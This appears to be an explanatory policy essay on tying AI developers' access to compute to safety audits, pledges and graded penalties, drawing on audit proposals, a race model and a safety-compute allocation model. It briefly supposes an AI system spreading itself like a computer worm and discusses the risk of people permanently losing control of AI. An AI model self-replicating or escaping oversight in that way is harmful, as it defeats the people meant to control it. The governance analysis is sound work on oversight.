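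| Proposal | Who judges | What follows a lapse | Partial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The government sets the risk profiles and providers apply them | A report to the government, or refusal of service | A provider can restrict access without ending it |
| Cloud enforcement | A regulator or the provider | A closed account or a lighter measure | Slower access, less compute, one job stopped, or a fine |
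| Public computing tiers (invented example) | The agency running the programme | A move to a lower tier | Yes, but the steps may be large |
| Licensed chips | One or more governments | The chip slows down or stops | A smaller allowance, in principle |
| Conditional treaty | A network of safety institutes | A pause in development | Some related proposals have several thresholds, based on model size |

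### What an audit would have to find

All these schemes need someone to check what happens inside the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors do this with access to confidential information. The auditors would examine the models' inner workings, how the developer trains them and divides its compute, and its records of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

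The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence outsiders can place in an audit. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. At level 2, they have access to more information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

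Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, with the help of short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and tests that destroy sample chips. Today's audits can't reliably catch a company that lies, which is a problem if an audit decides how much compute a developer gets. A company has more reason to mislead its auditors when a bad result would mean losing a data centre than when it would only cause embarrassment. A smaller penalty for each finding would reduce that incentive.

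An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire when the facts behind it change. They propose combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Without these updates, a supplier that adjusted a developer's compute once a year could be acting on old information, as the United States sometimes did with Cambodia's garment bonus.

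Auditors need some independence from the companies that pay them. The proposal would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, create a public-interest body to supervise auditors, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. Companies could correct factual errors, which would help catch false alarms before anyone withheld compute.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection, called a safe harbour, for good-faith safety research and auditing if the auditors follow established best practices. A regulator could offer similar protection to developers that find, disclose and correct their own failures. Without this protection, developers might avoid looking closely for problems.

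### Pledges, and money that could depend on them

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, with no penalties or monitoring system. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 30 yes-or-no questions to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

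Some companies may have done more than they published, particularly on security, which they have good reasons to keep secret. But a compute supplier could not have used these commitments as conditions, because nobody could verify whether a company had met them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, goes further by including independent auditors. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend). Internal teams check that the controls work, the auditors assess them, and a committee of each company's board oversees the results. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord is voluntary and sets no amount of compute for safety research.

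In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Auditors would find such a pledge hard to check. Anthropic, for example, plans its compute as a single pool, and its estimate that safety received about 6 per cent of its research compute relies on rough labels from one week in 2026. An experiment can also make a model both safer and more capable, so a developer could meet a quota partly by relabelling work it was already doing.

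Governments could tie money to audits more directly when they buy AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits in public procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer that failed an audit would face a full cutoff of government contracts but keep its private customers, so it would lose only part of its income.

### When less compute makes AI safer, and when it doesn't

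The threat of a penalty can deter a developer from breaking the rules, but a supplier also has to consider the effects of carrying it out. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that compete to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Under the model's assumptions, better-performing systems may be harder to make safe.

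Three numbers determine the result. Safety rises with safety compute at a rate α, and performance rises with performance compute at a rate β. The third number, θ, measures how much a gain in performance reduces safety. If all developers are alike and pay the same price, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only when

θ × β > α.

The left side is the harm to safety from performance spending, and the right side is the benefit from safety spending. Dearer compute therefore helps only if the harm is larger. (One sentence in the paper's introduction has this the wrong way round, but the abstract and the formal result agree with the version here.)

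Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Its compute then falls by half, and it halves the compute it uses for both safety and performance. Having less safety compute multiplies the odds by about 0.71. The lower performance makes the system easier to control, and how much this helps depends on θ.

| | If θ is 2 | If θ is 0.5 |
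|---|---|---|
| Odds before the cut | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Effect of less safety compute | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Effect of lower performance | × 2 | × 1.19 |
| Odds after the cut | 5.7 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Chance that this developer avoids a disaster | 85% | 77% |
| Chance that two such developers both avoid one (64% before) | 72% | 59% |

The same cut makes the world safer in one case and more dangerous in the other. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for real developers. They tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so the claims describe patterns in the model that haven't been proven in general.

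The model also implies that cutting off only one developer can be risky. A very large subsidy to one company can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A modest subsidy to a somewhat more careful company can increase the risk, because a rival may neglect safety to keep up. A partial cut to a careless developer could also increase the risk, since it gives the others an advantage but leaves the careless one in the race.

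However, prices in the model don't depend on behaviour, so developers can't get cheaper compute by being careful. The model therefore leaves out the main purpose of a conditional penalty. The paper suggests studying contracts that offer a discount in return for a commitment to safety.

### Cutting the stock, the growth or the activity

A supplier that takes back 5 per cent of a developer's compute usually lets the developer choose what to give up. In Gan's reference case, a company uses 50 per cent of its compute for research on more capable models, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. The company could absorb the whole penalty by ending its safety research, so a partial cut needs a rule that protects safety work.

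Gan asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. The model covers one company over 18 months, as it progresses from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The company's computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI without further measures, but also tests 25 per cent. The higher figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a regulator tries to reduce this risk while limiting how much customers lose and keeping delays under 12 months, in case a rival catches up.

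If customers give up enough compute to raise the safety share from 5 to about 15 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early reduces it to 51 per cent. Safety knowledge gained early protects all later work, and customers lose less early on because there is less compute and the models are weaker. If the initial risk is 25 per cent, the same approach reduces it to 14 per cent.

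Taking the compute from capability research instead also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once the research is finished. In the main case, customers are the better source if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the 18 months. Otherwise research should contribute too. The answer changes if a company already uses more than about 64 per cent of its compute for research. At Anthropic, at least 73 per cent went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that the compute should come from its research. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

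For a rough comparison, the two middle rows of this table apply Gan's equations to cuts in a company's total compute, a case Gan doesn't model. In both rows, the company keeps dividing its compute in the same proportions.

| Measure | When the most capable AI arrives | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | 75% |
| Halve the company's compute, but let it keep doubling every six months | Month 22 | About 66% |
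| Leave its compute alone, but allow no growth | Month 32 | About 63% |
| Move 9 percentage points from capability research to safety | Month 19 | 55% |

Halving a developer's compute hurts more at first, but after six months the developer has as much as it started with. By month 18 it has four times as much as one whose compute never grew. Stopping growth causes a longer delay and would break the 12-month limit. It may also be easier for a supplier to carry out, since nobody has to switch off machines that customers are using. But the developer feels little effect in the early months and may expect the supplier to relent.

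Moving compute to safety research reduces the risk most, with a delay of only about a month. Gan's main case uses an assumption that favors the two general cuts, which is that safety research depends on its share of compute and does not slow when the total shrinks. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a smaller total would also slow safety work.

A developer can also stop only the activity that causes concern. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives rewards. The rest of the company could continue operating, so the pause disrupted its work less than losing a data centre would have.

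But Anthropic imposed the pause on itself. It knew which environments were risky and decided when to restart them. A cloud provider that wanted to order the same pause would first have to identify those environments, which it can't do without seeing the developer's code. Outsiders can impose crude cuts more easily than precise ones, unless auditors tell them where the risks are.

### Immediate stops and hidden problems

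Some lapses leave no time for a graded response. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, copying itself from machine to machine. Taking away 20 per cent of its compute would be pointless if the remaining 80 per cent let it keep spreading. A developer that loses a fifth of its chips in the middle of a dangerous training run can still finish it, taking 25 per cent longer. If the finished model could cause irreversible harm, the supplier has to stop the run.

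The main objection is that developers will hide problems if reporting them leads to a shutdown. Uganda's donors created this incentive when they suspended aid after the government reported a theft. This incentive is more dangerous with AI, because often only the developer knows about a problem early enough to prevent harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency stop would cost a developer 40 and being caught hiding the problem would cost it 100. If auditors discover 30 per cent of hidden problems, concealment has an expected cost of 30, so a developer that cares only about money hides the problem. It would report the problem if auditors found more than 40 per cent of them, or if the penalty for concealment rose above 133.

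A regulator can also reduce what developers lose by reporting a problem. If it stops only the dangerous model and lets the developer use the chips for other work, the developer's loss might be 15 instead of 40, and reporting would be the better choice even at the original detection rate. A safe harbour would also help by removing any further punishment for faults that developers report themselves. The regulator can still reserve the full cutoff for developers that conceal a problem, provided it can show that they knew about it.
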